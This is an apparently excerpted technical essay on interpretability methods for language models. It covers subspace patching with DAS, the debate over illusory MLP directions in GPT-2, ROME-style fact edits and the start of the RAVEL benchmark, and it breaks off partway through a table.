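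Still, a simple example shows why single neurons might fail here. Suppose one neuron computes *a* · (*w* − *x*) for some fixed vector *a*, another computes *a* · (*x* − *w*), and both set negative values to zero. Their sum is zero if the objects match and almost always positive otherwise, so the relation lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the base has a mismatched pair with activations (0, 2), and the source has a matching pair with (0, 0). Copying the first neuron changes nothing, since it is 0 in both. Copying along the diagonal gives (−1, 1), whose sum is zero, so the next layer responds as if the pair matched, even though no real input could give the first neuron a negative activation. The objects can't be identified from the sum, since adding the same vector to both leaves it unchanged.

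### A relation, or the things it relates?

A subspace can pass the test for *w* = *x* without storing that relation. If it stored the objects *w* and *x* themselves, a patch would copy both from the source, and later layers could compare them and reach the same answer. The rank doesn't rule this out, because an eight-dimensional subspace can hold much more than one yes-or-no value.

Geiger and colleagues therefore froze the rotation that picked out the subspace for *w* = *x*, then trained a second rotation within that subspace to look for one half the size that carried the identity of *w*. This search scored 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance. The search for *w* in the whole first layer had also failed, so the results fit a network that computes the relation early and discards the objects' identities.

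Their second experiment had a different result. They further trained BERT, an early language model with 12 layers and states of 768 numbers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each pair differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication. If people are not playing sitars, it does not follow that they are not playing instruments, because they may be playing other ones. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first of the two differing words implies the second.

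Learned subspaces of 256 dimensions in the layer 9 state of BERT's classification token matched this algorithm perfectly, while the nearest neuron-aligned choice scored 0.51. But when Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the words, they found a word's identity there with 0.97 to 0.98 accuracy. They conclude that what had looked like a representation of entailment was a "data structure" that recorded the two words.

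Intervening on a subspace that encodes only entailment should change the relation and leave the words intact, whereas intervening on one that holds the two words would replace them, which could disturb anything else the network uses them for. In the equality task, the relation exists as a separate quantity by the end of the first layer, but if the BERT subspace holds the two words, BERT would not yet have compared them at layer 9. An accuracy of 100% for the named variable is compatible with either case, so a separate test is needed to tell whether the subspace encodes the relation or the words.

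The test on BERT has weaknesses, however. Its output has only two values, and every pair of words consists of a more general term and a more specific one, so the test can't distinguish a record of how general each word is from a record of which word it is. The paper's description of the test pairs also doesn't make clear whether the source kept the base's first word. If it did, copying the relation and copying the second word would give the same answer, and the second rotation might have isolated the relation again. Overfitting is also a greater concern here. A 256-dimensional subspace of 768 dimensions has about 131,000 free parameters, and these accuracies were also measured on the training pairs, which numbered 10,000 to 24,000.

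The control on untrained networks, where DAS beat chance only if the hidden layer was very wide, supports the equality experiment better than the BERT one. The trained equality networks had 16 and 32 neurons per layer, and DAS did no better than chance on untrained networks that narrow. Geiger and colleagues take the control as evidence that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure, which is fair for narrow layers but not for very wide ones. The control covered only these simple networks, so it doesn't show how much DAS could extract from an untrained BERT.

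### Price brackets in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) moved to a general-purpose language model, Alpaca, which is the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price bracket and an amount, and asks for "yes" if the amount falls inside the bracket and "no" otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues chose such a simple task because the models of that size they tried failed at most tasks with an intermediate step.

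They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* stores whether the amount is above the lower limit, and checks the upper limit at the end.
- *Left and right boundary* stores the results of both checks.
- *Mid-point distance* stores the middle of the bracket, then checks whether the amount is within half a bracket's width of it.
- *Bracket identity* stores the two limits and does all the comparing at the end.

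For a state of 4,096 numbers, running DAS separately at every possible rank is impractical. Wu and colleagues introduced a variant, *Boundless DAS*, that learns the rank along with the rotation. It rotates the state as before and gives each variable the run of new coordinates between two movable boundaries, *a* and *b*. Instead of copying a coordinate completely or not at all, it blends the two states:

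new value of coordinate *i* = (1 − *m_i*) × base value + *m_i* × source value,

*m_i* = σ((*i* − *a*)/*β*) × σ((*b* − *i*)/*β*), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The weight *m_i* is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. The temperature *β* controls how sharply it changes. Wu and colleagues lowered *β* from 50 to 0.1 during training. At 50, a coordinate ten places inside the upper boundary and far from the lower one has a weight of 0.55, and a coordinate ten places outside the upper boundary has a weight of 0.45. A small shift of the boundary then changes many weights slightly, and gradient descent can use the effect on the output to adjust the boundary. At 0.1, the same two weights are 1 and 0 to many decimal places. For the final test, Wu and colleagues rounded every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the blend into an ordinary subspace patch.

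They trained the patches at seven layers and at each token from the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best accuracy for each algorithm on new examples, alongside the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Random rotation | Boundless DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | 0.60 | 0.72 |

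The algorithms that store boundary checks gained 0.36 to 0.40 over a random rotation, and the other two gained 0.10 to 0.12. The variables first became clear around layer 10, at a token shortly after the amount, and appeared at the final token in later layers. Some scores exceeded Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85, which can happen if a patch moves the model into a state where it answers more reliably.

Alpaca may still store the bracket and its mid-point, despite their low scores. The limits appear earlier in the prompt than any of the tokens Wu and colleagues patched, and later tokens can still attend to them there. But from the amount onwards, swapping the result of a check controls the answer much better than swapping the bracket does.

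The left-boundary test can require an answer that differs from the correct answers to both inputs. In one pair, the base has a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source has a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The correct answer to both is "no", because the base amount is too low and the source amount is too high. But copying only "above the lower limit" from source to base should produce "yes". Copying the source's final answer would give "no", as would copying its amount, because 9.50 is also above the base's upper limit.

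Such pairs make up only part of the data, so it helps to estimate how well a subspace could score by carrying the final answer. Wu and colleagues trained one left-boundary patch with a fixed bracket of 5.49 to 8.49, then tested it unchanged on a bracket of 2.51 to 5.51. If amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 9.99, copying the final answer agrees with the left-boundary algorithm on about 83% of pairs with the first bracket but only 62% with the second. The patch scored 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second. The second score is therefore much better evidence for a separate boundary check than the first.

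The patches for both boundaries also transferred to prompts with different wording. The best accuracy was 0.83 both when the prompt began with irrelevant sentences, such as one about cheetahs hosting parties, and when it asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.84 in both cases. With the new answer words, the patches worked less well in the top layers at the final token, which suggests that the state there already contains the specific output word.

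Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. The best patch still produced the predicted answer 71% of the time. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. Another explanation is that the patch affects the output more strongly than the model's own computation does, because it was trained to produce the correct answer whether or not the unpatched model would have given it.

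In a LLaMA model with random weights, the search scored between 0% and 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The patches raised the probability of "yes" or "no" without distinguishing the two cases, and the same procedure could also raise the probability of "dog" and "give". These patches scored 0% on every transfer test and on a second random model. The transfer results are therefore the strongest reason to believe that the structure in the trained Alpaca is real.

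The successful subspaces took up 5–10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, for a value that is either true or false. That is an upper limit, since the search is not guaranteed to find the smallest subspace that works. But the experiment does not show that Alpaca stores each check along a single direction, and Wu and colleagues did not repeat the second-rotation test to see what else the subspaces held. Researchers still use the method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied it as one of several tests of whether language models copy rare and common words in the same way.

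### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

A more recent experiment asks a harder version of the same question. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two numbers and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger if

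log *r*₁ + log *s*₁ − log *r*₂ − log *s*₂ > 0.

There are two natural ways to group the terms. A person might convert both quantities to a common unit and compare the results:

(log *r*₁ + log *s*₁) − (log *r*₂ + log *s*₂).

Or one could compare number with number and unit with unit, then add the two differences:

(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂).

The groupings give identical sums, so a model's answers to ordinary inputs can't show which one it uses. Patching can distinguish them because each grouping has different intermediate values to swap. Suppose one source asks about 110 cm and 1.2 m, and another about 2 m and 900 cm. The second quantity is larger in both. In base-10 logarithms, the number difference in the first source is +1.96 and the unit difference in the second is +2. If the model stores these differences, patching in both should make it choose the first quantity.

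Sasaki and colleagues trained subspaces for both groupings and for two finer divisions. On matched pairs of inputs in Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over three middle layers, the number and unit differences scored 0.891. The two converted quantities scored 0.808, the number difference with each unit stored separately 0.805, and all four terms stored separately 0.777. Random rotations scored near the chance level of 0.50. Exchanging the sources of the trained subspaces also brought the score near chance, which shows that the two subspaces had distinct roles. The number and unit differences also scored highest in other models, with other units, and for total subspace sizes from 256 to 2,048 dimensions.

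The fairest comparison is between 0.891 and 0.808, because both hypotheses have two variables with 512 dimensions each. The finer divisions require the patch to combine three or four sources, which is harder. Even the fairest comparison favours the higher-scoring hypothesis, because Sasaki and colleagues focused on the last token of the second unit, where the patches for the differences worked best. If a model converted each quantity where it appears in the text, it would keep the first result at an earlier token, which a patch at this token could not change.

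They also argue that the models rely on rough cues instead of exact conversion. The patching doesn't establish this, since adding exact number and unit differences is a correct method. The evidence for rough cues comes from the models' errors. Qwen3-4B-Base was right only 75–79% of the time when one quantity was less than about 1.6 times the other. In these close cases, which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the exact ratio of the quantities explained 2%. So the patching favours the grouping, and the errors suggest that the model weighs the two parts crudely.

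### Editing a state without training the edit

All the subspaces above come from a search that rewards the desired output, which is why they need so many controls. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) instead fit an equation to a network's states without looking at what happens when those states change, and then use the equation to edit the states.

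The equation treats an input as a set of *fillers* in *roles*. In the list Q, M, Z, the letter Z is a filler and "third" is its role. Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*. Their tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is the table of every entry of *f* multiplied by every entry of *r*. The method, called DISCOVER, adds these tables together, applies a matrix *W* to turn the total into a vector of the right length, and adds a constant vector *b*:

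*h* ≈ *W*(*f*_Q ⊗ *r*_first + *f*_M ⊗ *r*_second + *f*_Z ⊗ *r*_third) + *b*.

Training adjusts the vectors, *W* and *b* to bring the result as close as possible to the network's actual states. To replace Z with U, the researcher computes

*h*′ = *h* − *W*(*f*_Z ⊗ *r*_third) + *W*(*f*_U ⊗ *r*_third).

McCoy and colleagues call this *constituent surgery*. If the equation were exact, the edit would add the difference between the states for Q, M, U and Q, M, Z, so it would have the same effect as patching from an ideal source input that differs in one letter, without running that input.

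In small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, these edits changed the output as intended almost every time. McCoy and colleagues then tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. Average accuracy was 90.3%. Replacing a number in an arithmetic problem worked 98% of the time, as did moving an adjective, for example making the model respond to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite instead of the tourists.

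This success is harder to attribute to the search. In terms of the earlier approximation, fitting the states selects directions only by how much inputs differ along them, regardless of how strongly the output responds. If the edits then change the output correctly, that is separate evidence that the model uses those directions.

The edits, however, are much less local than a subspace patch. McCoy and colleagues assumed that each token's state in GPT-OSS also contains some information about every earlier token, so they edited all the affected tokens at every layer. When they edited only the tokens directly concerned, replacing a filler worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to stay mostly at its own token, while information about its place in the sentence spreads to other tokens. The researcher must also propose the roles in advance.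 The edits change the model's record of its input, so a correct answer after replacing 3 with 8 shows that GPT-OSS can redo the calculation, but not that it stores an intermediate result the way the equality network stores *w* = *x*.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether fillers and roles have separate codes or whether the network has an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "C in third place". They left certain combinations out when fitting the equation, then tested it on lists that contained them. If the vectors were unrelated, the best strategy would be to place the unfamiliar letters at random in the remaining positions, which succeeds one time in six when there are three of them. For lists with several unfamiliar combinations, the equation did well above that level in all the small networks except a transformer trained to interleave letters. It also did so for the states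 that large language models form at the full stop after a list or sentence. In these cases, the codes fitted for C in other places and for other letters in third place were enough to predict the state for the combination that had been left out.

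## Name position in GPT-2: the dispute over illusory subspaces

Nobody knew how Alpaca compares prices before Wu and colleagues searched it with DAS, so they had no independent account to check their result against. GPT-2 Small offers a better test because researchers had already traced how it handles one task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, ran DAS on that task in two places. They found a direction that fits the known mechanism in one place, and a direction in the other that also shifts the answer even though it lies in a component that seems to play no part in the task. They called the second result an *interpretability illusion*.

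Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label and most of the evidence for it. The two sides overlap, however. Atticus Geiger, the lead author of the paper that introduced DAS, signed the reply and also co-wrote the conference version of the criticism, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

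### The task and the known circuit

The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John were in the kitchen, and John passed a cup to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called *indirect object identification*.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified the parts of GPT-2 Small that solve this task. Most are *attention heads*, which work in parallel within each attention layer. A head computes a query at the current word, compares it with a key at each earlier word, and copies information from the words that match best. At the last word of the prompt, four "S-Inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal about the repeated name to the residual stream. "Name Mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal in their queries, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

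The signal is mostly about position, in effect "don't attend to the first name" or "don't attend to the second name". This is a yes/no feature, so it is a good candidate for a single direction. An exploratory experiment in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) supports treating the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads as separate steps. It measured how much a Name Mover's output affects the answer before and after changing an S-Inhibition head. The effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size.

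To test for the position feature, Makelov and colleagues paired prompts that differ only in the order of the names:

- Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to
- Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to

The answer to both prompts is "Mary". But if a patch copies only the position feature, the Name Movers should attend to the wrong name and the model should answer "John". A patch can't pass this test by copying the source prompt's answer, because that answer is also "Mary".

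The prompts used 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, half of them kept for testing, along with a sentence template that did not appear in training. On the test prompts GPT-2 Small was right about 91% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.3, which makes "Mary" about 27 times as likely as "John". The main score was the share of this difference that a patch removes:

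fall in logit difference = 1 − (patched difference / unpatched difference).

At 0% the patch has done nothing, at 100% the two names are equally likely, and at 200% the preference has reversed completely.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov and colleagues explain the supposed illusion with a network that copies its input, a single number *x*. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*.

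The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also holds *x*, but it is *disconnected* because its output weight is zero. The second unit is *dormant* because it is zero for every input, although changing it would change the output.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying the first unit has no effect on the output, and copying the second changes nothing because it is zero in both states. But patching along the diagonal between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), does change the output. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along the diagonal is 2.83, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

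The diagonal therefore does as well on the test as the true unit, even though the third unit still holds the base value. For any base *x* and source *x*′, the patched state is ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), and the output is *x*′. As in the two-coordinate example of Tanyel and Ayvaz, only the patch links the two units. The patch sets the dormant unit to 2. No input produces that value together with these values of the other units, so the patched state is off-distribution.

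Patching more of the state removes the effect. If we copy the first two units separately, the state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. This patch covers a plane that includes the diagonal, but it no longer turns a difference in one unit into a change in the other.

The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in real transformers have room for such pairs. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP expands the residual stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix *W* to get back to 768 numbers. *W* must therefore map at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space to zero. These dimensions form its *null space*, and the directions perpendicular to them form its *row space*. Changing the activations only within the null space can't affect the rest of the model.

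Any patching direction *v* splits into a null-space part *v*_null and a row-space part *v*_row. With *Δ* = *h_s* − *h_b* as before, the patched output of the MLP is

*Wh* = *Wh_b* + (*v*_null · *Δ* + *v*_row · *Δ*) *Wv*_row.

The null-space part drops out of the last factor because *W* maps it to zero, but it remains inside the brackets. It can therefore determine how far the patch moves the output, even though it has no effect on the output by itself. If the inputs don't differ along *v*_row, the null-space part alone determines this distance.

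Patching along *v* = cos *α* *n* + sin *α* *r*, where *n* is a disconnected unit vector and *r* is a dormant one, moves the state along *r* by cos *α* sin *α* times the difference between the inputs along *n*. This shift is largest when *n* and *r* are mixed equally, at *α* = 45 degrees, where it equals half that difference.

Based on the formula, one can test the original patch by removing the null-space part of *v*, rescaling what remains to length 1, and patching along that. Most of the effect should remain if the original patch worked because the inputs differ along a direction that later layers use, but most of it should disappear if the row-space part is dormant.

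Wu and colleagues applied this test to the toy network and reported that the true unit fails. The row space there is the line through (0, 2, 1), so the row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

That loss comes from the length of the vector, which is only 0.45. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but rescaling removes the loss, because the patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. Their objection still holds in another form, since the row-space part of the illusory diagonal lies on the same line and also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and the true unit only 20%. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the true unit in the network that was meant to illustrate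 the problem.

The test fails here because a network with one output has a one-dimensional row space, so removing the null-space part of any direction leaves a vector on the same line. The row space of a GPT-2 MLP has 768 dimensions, and different directions can give different results there.

Wu and colleagues also object more generally that inputs move a network's state in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these need not be perpendicular to the null space of the later layers. In the toy network, the inputs move the state along (1, 0, 1), which lies partly in the null space. A faithful direction may therefore have a large null-space part. They are right, so the size of that part does not show whether a direction is illusory. The test in GPT-2, however, depends on how much of the effect disappears when the null-space part is removed.

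### Two directions in layer 8

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train single directions at the last word of the prompt, in two places between the S-Inhibition heads and the main Name Movers. One was the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the other was the residual stream just after layer 8. They also calculated a direction without DAS, by taking the gradient of the Name Movers' attention to one name over the other. In the table, IIA is the share of patches after which the model gives the subject's name.

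| What the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual direction, null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
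| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradient direction, row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the diagonal in the toy network. Its null-space and row-space parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that is optimal under the formula. Prompts with different name orders separate much more clearly along the null-space part. Removing that part cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Copying the whole hidden layer instead makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found that what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the gradient direction normally depends only weakly on name order, but the patch makes this dependence strong and reverses its sense.

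The remaining 13.5% shows that the prompts differ a little along the row-space part. That part is therefore not completely dormant, and the toy network is only an approximate model of this direction.

A single direction might also be too small to hold what the MLP stores, so Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces. This raised the MLP's score to 62%, with an IIA of 13%. They then split each of the 100 directions into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional space spanned by all the parts. The score dropped to 17% and the IIA to 2%, just as copying the first two units separately removes the effect in the toy network. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the results almost unchanged, with a score of 200% and an IIA of 86%.

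Wu and colleagues read the MLP's IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. The figure is far below both GPT-2's own accuracy on the task and what DAS had reached in Alpaca even on prompts unlike those in training. They add that a large proportional fall in logit difference can leave the model's answer unchanged. For example, if a patch lowers one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by half but the model still favors that name.

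The GPT-2 case is very different from that example. A 46.7% fall from a typical logit difference of 3.3 cuts the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 27 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading. Three components with effects this large could together reverse the answer.

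Which score matters depends on the claim. Experimenters who required a high IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction as the position variable, so the example gives no reason to distrust results with a high IIA. But experimenters who look for partial contributions, as people who trace circuits usually do, could easily have added this MLP to the circuit by mistake.

Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP direction, because the test prompts had new names, objects, places and wording. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions at every layer on prompts with only two names. These directions did worse on new names than on the training names. In layers where the full dataset had given no good direction, they had little effect even on the training names.

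### Evidence for the residual direction

The null-space test is less exact in the residual stream. Every direction there can affect at least one later layer, so Makelov and colleagues used the null space of three Name Mover heads' query matrices. Together, these matrices read only 192 of the 768 dimensions, so a random unit vector would have about half its length in the part they read. The residual direction has 91% of its length in that part, and patching that part alone preserves most of the effect. Patching the null-space part still has an effect of 13.9%, presumably because other heads can read it.

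Other evidence doesn't depend on this choice of null space. The residual direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The gradient comes from the attention of heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, so two different methods find similar directions. Makelov and colleagues also measured what each component adds along the residual direction and found that only the S-Inhibition heads added different amounts for the two name orders. When the MLP direction is patched, the MLP's output also points roughly along the residual direction, but the MLP adds little along it on ordinary prompts.

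The residual stream also has an architectural advantage. Every component that updates the last word adds its output to that word's residual stream, so no signal at that word can bypass a patch there. By contrast, the S-Inhibition signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP also uses it.

The MLP direction has more effect than the whole layer that contains it, but the residual direction also has more effect than its whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), so this excess alone is not a reason for suspicion. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute such excesses largely to the training objective, as the experiments on sentiment show more fully. The MLP differs in that copying its whole hidden layer doesn't move the answer towards "John" at all.

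Wu and colleagues ran their own search with single DAS directions and found the feature in the same place as Makelov and colleagues did. At the last word, the IIA was 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention, and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. It was 4% in the hidden activations of the MLP and about 0% in the MLP's input and output. Joining the states of the 16 earlier tokens at layer 7 gave only 3%, so the feature is not spread across those tokens.

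Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a head can contribute to a feature even if its own IIA is low. Every head in layer 8 scored 0% by itself. When they combined all the heads except one, the score fell most when the missing head was 6 or 10, the two that Wang and colleagues had identified in that layer. Yet heads 6 and 10 together scored below 20%, and a high score required nearly all the heads. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the feature jointly.

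Each head may also move the odds only part of the way, which IIA doesn't measure. By the standard Wu and colleagues apply to the MLP, head 6's score of 0% would rule it out too, even though leaving it out does damage. The 4% is therefore weak evidence that the MLP has no role, and patching its whole hidden layer gives better evidence.

Wu and colleagues also searched for the name of the indirect object itself, using 20-dimensional subspaces. In the output of the attention heads before the layer mixes them, DAS reached 13%, compared with 0% for whole-state patching. They consider this a structure that ordinary patching had missed. They may be right, but Makelov and colleagues also found a learned subspace in the MLP that worked where the whole state didn't, so this result needs the same checks.

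### Changing a fact without finding it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern more strongly in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that the larger GPT-2 XL knows, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in the hidden layer of an MLP, at the last token of the subject's name, to make the model complete one fact's prompt with the other fact's answer. In many layers, patching along these directions usually worked, but patching along only their row-space parts did not, and neither did copying the whole hidden layer.

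The objection about overfitting is much stronger for the experiments on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues point out that the only high-level model this could support is "return the answer of the source", which isn't an interesting account of how a network recalls facts. They would instead train on many facts and test on different ones.

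For a single pair, it is enough to patch along a direction that combines the null-space part of the difference between the two states with a row-space direction that favours the new answer. The trained directions look much like this, as their null-space parts had a cosine similarity of around 0.9 with the difference between the two subjects' states. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

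The position direction generalises to new inputs but rarely changes the answer. The fact directions do change the answer, but there were no new facts to test them on. So neither example is an MLP direction with a high IIA on new inputs.

The experiment on facts still matters for model editing, where fitting one fact at a time is normal. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP:

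*W*′ = *W* + *ab*ᵀ.

For a hidden state *h*, this rank-one edit adds (*b* · *h*)*a* to the MLP's output. A patch along *v* adds (*v* · *Δ*)*Wv*. The two additions are equal at the patched word if *a* = (*v* · *Δ*)*Wv*, for any *b* with *b* · *h_b* = 1. Every single-direction patch in an MLP therefore has a matching rank-one edit. The edit is permanent and acts on every word, while the patch acts on only one. Makelov and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to the answers.

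They also did the reverse, approximating existing ROME edits with an intervention on one direction, *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*, where *v* need not have length 1. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the approximation closely matched the edits. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. After they removed the null-space part of *v*, this ratio fell below 0.001 in every case.

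This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. The layer need not store the fact if the edit can take a difference between subjects that normally doesn't affect the layer's output and connect it to an output that the layer doesn't normally produce. This isn't a flaw in the edit, since its purpose is to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact, even if the edit generalises.

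### A silent layer, or two signals that cancel?

Makelov and colleagues themselves discuss another possible explanation of the MLP direction for name position. The layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the position but have opposite effects on the answer. Copying the whole layer would change both subspaces, and their effects would cancel, while copying only one would change the answer.

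The toy network allows the same description. Measure its state along the two diagonals (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0) and along the third unit, and its output becomes

*x* − *x* + *x*.

Replacing either the first or the last *x* with *x*′ gives *x*′. In these coordinates, the illusory diagonal carries one of three copies of the input. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct description, and that causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer the original units. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, and their appendix gives a rotation in which the diagonal takes over the role of the true unit.

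They think cancellation is implausible in GPT-2, and their best evidence is an experiment with a random MLP. They gave an MLP random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as those of the layer 8 MLP, and fed it the same residual stream. They then trained a DAS direction on its hidden activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the original direction in the real MLP had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the real MLP is not evidence that training put a position signal there.

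Makelov and colleagues also explain why these directions should be common. Suppose one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it. Any MLP in between receives the feature as part of its input, and its hidden activations usually preserve it. When they added or subtracted a random direction at 0.1% of the residual stream's length, a linear classifier trained on the hidden activations identified which they had done 83% of the time. The MLP's output matrix *W* has full rank, so some hidden direction also produces whatever the later component reads. DAS only has to combine this direction with one that encodes the feature. If every MLP between two communicating components contains such a combined direction, the cancellation view implies that all these MLPs take part in the task, which is hard to reconcile with circuits in which most MLPs seem to do little.

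Makelov and colleagues also argue that strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. This argument is less convincing, partly because researchers have found attention heads that work against each other, and partly because the cancellation here needs no coincidence. The sum and the difference of any disconnected direction and any dormant direction have opposite effects by construction. Since a description in terms of such a pair is always possible, it is more uninformative than improbable.

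The choice between the descriptions also depends on whether a model's components are meaningful units. In GPT-2, the toy network's true unit corresponds to a signal in the residual stream, while the disconnected and dormant directions are inside an MLP. A rotation that swapped their roles would have to mix the residual stream with the MLP. Makelov and colleagues defend treating these components as separate by pointing out that tasks which rearrange text from the prompt mostly rely on attention heads, while MLPs have mainly been found to help recall facts and common word pairs. They concede that they have no definition of the true mechanism and can't rule out a role for any particular MLP.

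Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, but regard them as ordinary features of representational geometry and as possible evidence of "latent causal structure". That view is reasonable if the question is what an intervention can make GPT-2 do, but it doesn't help explain why GPT-2 answers "Mary" on an ordinary prompt. Neither two signals that cancel nor a silent layer contributes to that choice, so under both descriptions something else must explain it.

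Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it, as well as its effect on the output. Huang and Hahn followed the advice about the residual stream in their GPT-2 experiments. They add that their method should avoid illusory directions anyway, because it looks for subspaces that share little information, and an illusory direction shares a lot of information with the direction that cancels it. But searching in the residual stream is not a complete safeguard, because Sutter and colleagues treat the MLP direction as a special case of a wider class, parasite features. These can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that steers the output, even when the first direction is not in a null space.

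## Facts about cities: separating several attributes in one state

The name-position experiments targeted a single yes/no feature. The state at a word like "Paris" may hold many attributes, including the city's country, language and continent. A patch that changes one of these should leave the others unchanged. If we copy only the country from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this requirement into a benchmark.

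### The RAVEL benchmark

RAVEL covers five types of *entity*: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has its own *attributes*, and cities have six: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The full dataset contains 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates for them. For their experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept 800 cities and 90 templates on which the model answered correctly about 97% of the time, so errors it makes without patching can explain few of the failed patches.

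There are two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt asks for a fact, as in "Paris is in the continent of". An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mentions the city without asking anything. The base input is always an attribute prompt, while the source can be either kind. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, a good subspace for the continent would give these results:

| Base prompt | Answer before the patch | Answer after the patch | Score it counts towards |
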